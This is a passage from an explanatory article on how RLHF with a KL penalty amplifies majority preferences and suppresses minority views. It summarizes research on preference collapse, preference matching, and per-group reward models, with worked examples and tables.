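The ratio of the two replies' probabilities is therefore the starting ratio times 1.5^(1/β). If both replies start out equally likely and β = 1, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, and the assistant gives the lenient reply 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant gives the lenient reply 98% of the time. Without any penalty, it would give the lenient reply every time, even if only 51% of people preferred it.

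The starting model also matters:

| KL penalty (β) | Even start | Start: 80% lenient | Start: 20% lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

Each cell shows how often the trained assistant gives the lenient reply. A strong penalty preserves the starting model's leanings, and a weak one amplifies the majority's preference. The assistant reproduces the split among the annotators only when the starting model is evenly split between the replies and β = 1.

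Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that RLHF is biased even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the assistant practically disregards minority preferences. Replacing the KL penalty with other measures from the same family doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but the training still optimizes for the wrong target.

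In experiments with two small models, researchers found that the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled replies. They suspect that length is a cause. If each word or word fragment has a probability of 50%, a reply ten fragments longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. It is therefore unrealistic to expect two particular replies to start out equally likely. But the same verdict can be worded in thousands of ways, and what matters for a minority view is the combined probability of those wordings, which these experiments did not measure.

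The effect of a 0.1 penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Xiao and colleagues point out that real reward models are often overfitted, in which case β may usefully correct the scale of their scores. The 98% in the example is therefore what full optimization would produce with accurate scores, not a measurement of any deployed assistant.

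Ordinary ICM labels make matters worse before reinforcement learning begins. If every comparison like this one is labeled "lenient reply better", the labels omit the disagreement, and widening the gap between the two replies' scores always improves the fit to the labels, so no finite gap is best.

The calculation applies to assistants and other systems that learn by maximizing a reward. A developer who only needs a toxicity classifier can avoid this stage by training the classifier directly on soft labels.

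### Changing how the reward is used

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, −log π, where π is the probability the assistant gives to its reply. The best solution then becomes

new probability ∝ e^r

which gives 60% and 40% in the example, whatever the starting model preferred. They call this preference matching.

The simple version failed in practice because it encouraged variety among all possible strings of text, including meaningless ones. One trained model answered by repeating the word "thank". The team therefore applied the new term only to replies that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. A minority reply that is very unlikely under the starting model would not benefit fully from the new term.

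This version brought the assistant's preferences closer to those of the reward model. With β = 1, the divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller one. In one Llama setting with β = 0.1, the divergence fell from 1.53 to 1.33, but the average reply grew from 131 to 256 tokens and the text became somewhat less predictable, which can mean less fluent.

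The experiments compared the assistant with the reward model, not with people. If training on majority labels has made the reward model score replies as if everyone prefers the lenient one, preference matching will reproduce that mistake in the assistant.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing the average reward. A KL penalty can counteract this but doesn't remove the cause. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each answer by the model's current probability of giving it, so a common answer gets less reward each time. The model should then give answers in proportion to their rewards.

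A developer would need to convert Bradley-Terry scores before using this method. Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 0.405 and 0 describe the same preference as 10.405 and 10. If replies appeared in proportion to their raw scores, the lenient reply would appear 100% of the time with the first pair and 51% with the second. Using e^r as the reward, where r is the score, gives 60% in both cases.

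Another option is to give full reward to any answer that a substantial camp accepts. Both verdicts on the tweet would then earn 1, so the reward would not favor the majority. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training with a small KL penalty can still push a model toward only a few of the acceptable answers if the model cannot represent the ideal mixture exactly. This prediction is theoretical and qualitative, but it suggests that equal rewards alone may not keep the model giving both verdicts.

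### Separate rewards for each group

A single score per reply hides who prefers it. Xiao and colleagues cite two analyses from 2024, by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, which argue that one reward function cannot represent or balance groups with different preferences. A developer could instead train a reward model for each camp and then decide how to combine the scores. Here are invented scores for three replies about the tweet:

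| Reply | Lenient camp (60%) | Strict camp (40%) | Weighted average | Worse-off camp's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Remove it | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Explain both views | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |

Maximizing the average score selects "leave it up", while maximizing the score of the worse-off camp selects the reply that explains both views. If the model collapses onto that single reply, it does little harm, because the reply contains the minority's view. This remedy suits an assistant that should present several views, but it doesn't make the assistant's verdicts match the spread of opinion.

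Protecting the worst-off group can give a tiny group a veto. Suppose everyone rates a refusal to answer 2, and 1% of people rate the balanced reply 0. The rule then selects the refusal, although the other 99% prefer the balanced reply. A developer could ignore groups below a certain size, but would then be deciding which minorities to protect.

The scores of different camps are also hard to compare. Adding 7 to all of the strict camp's scores would not change any preference that its reward model predicts. But the worse-off camp's score would become 7 for "leave it up" and 6 for the balanced reply, so the rule would switch to "leave it up". We can't tell from preferences between replies how much each camp minds losing. The developer has to set a common scale, for example by asking people how much each outcome would harm them.

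A developer who uses separate rewards needs to know the camps and have enough labels from each. Demographic groups are a poor substitute for camps when most disagreement occurs within those groups. And if a camp is split 60–40 on a question, training an assistant on that camp's reward with a weak KL penalty will suppress the camp's minority view, just as it would for the whole population.
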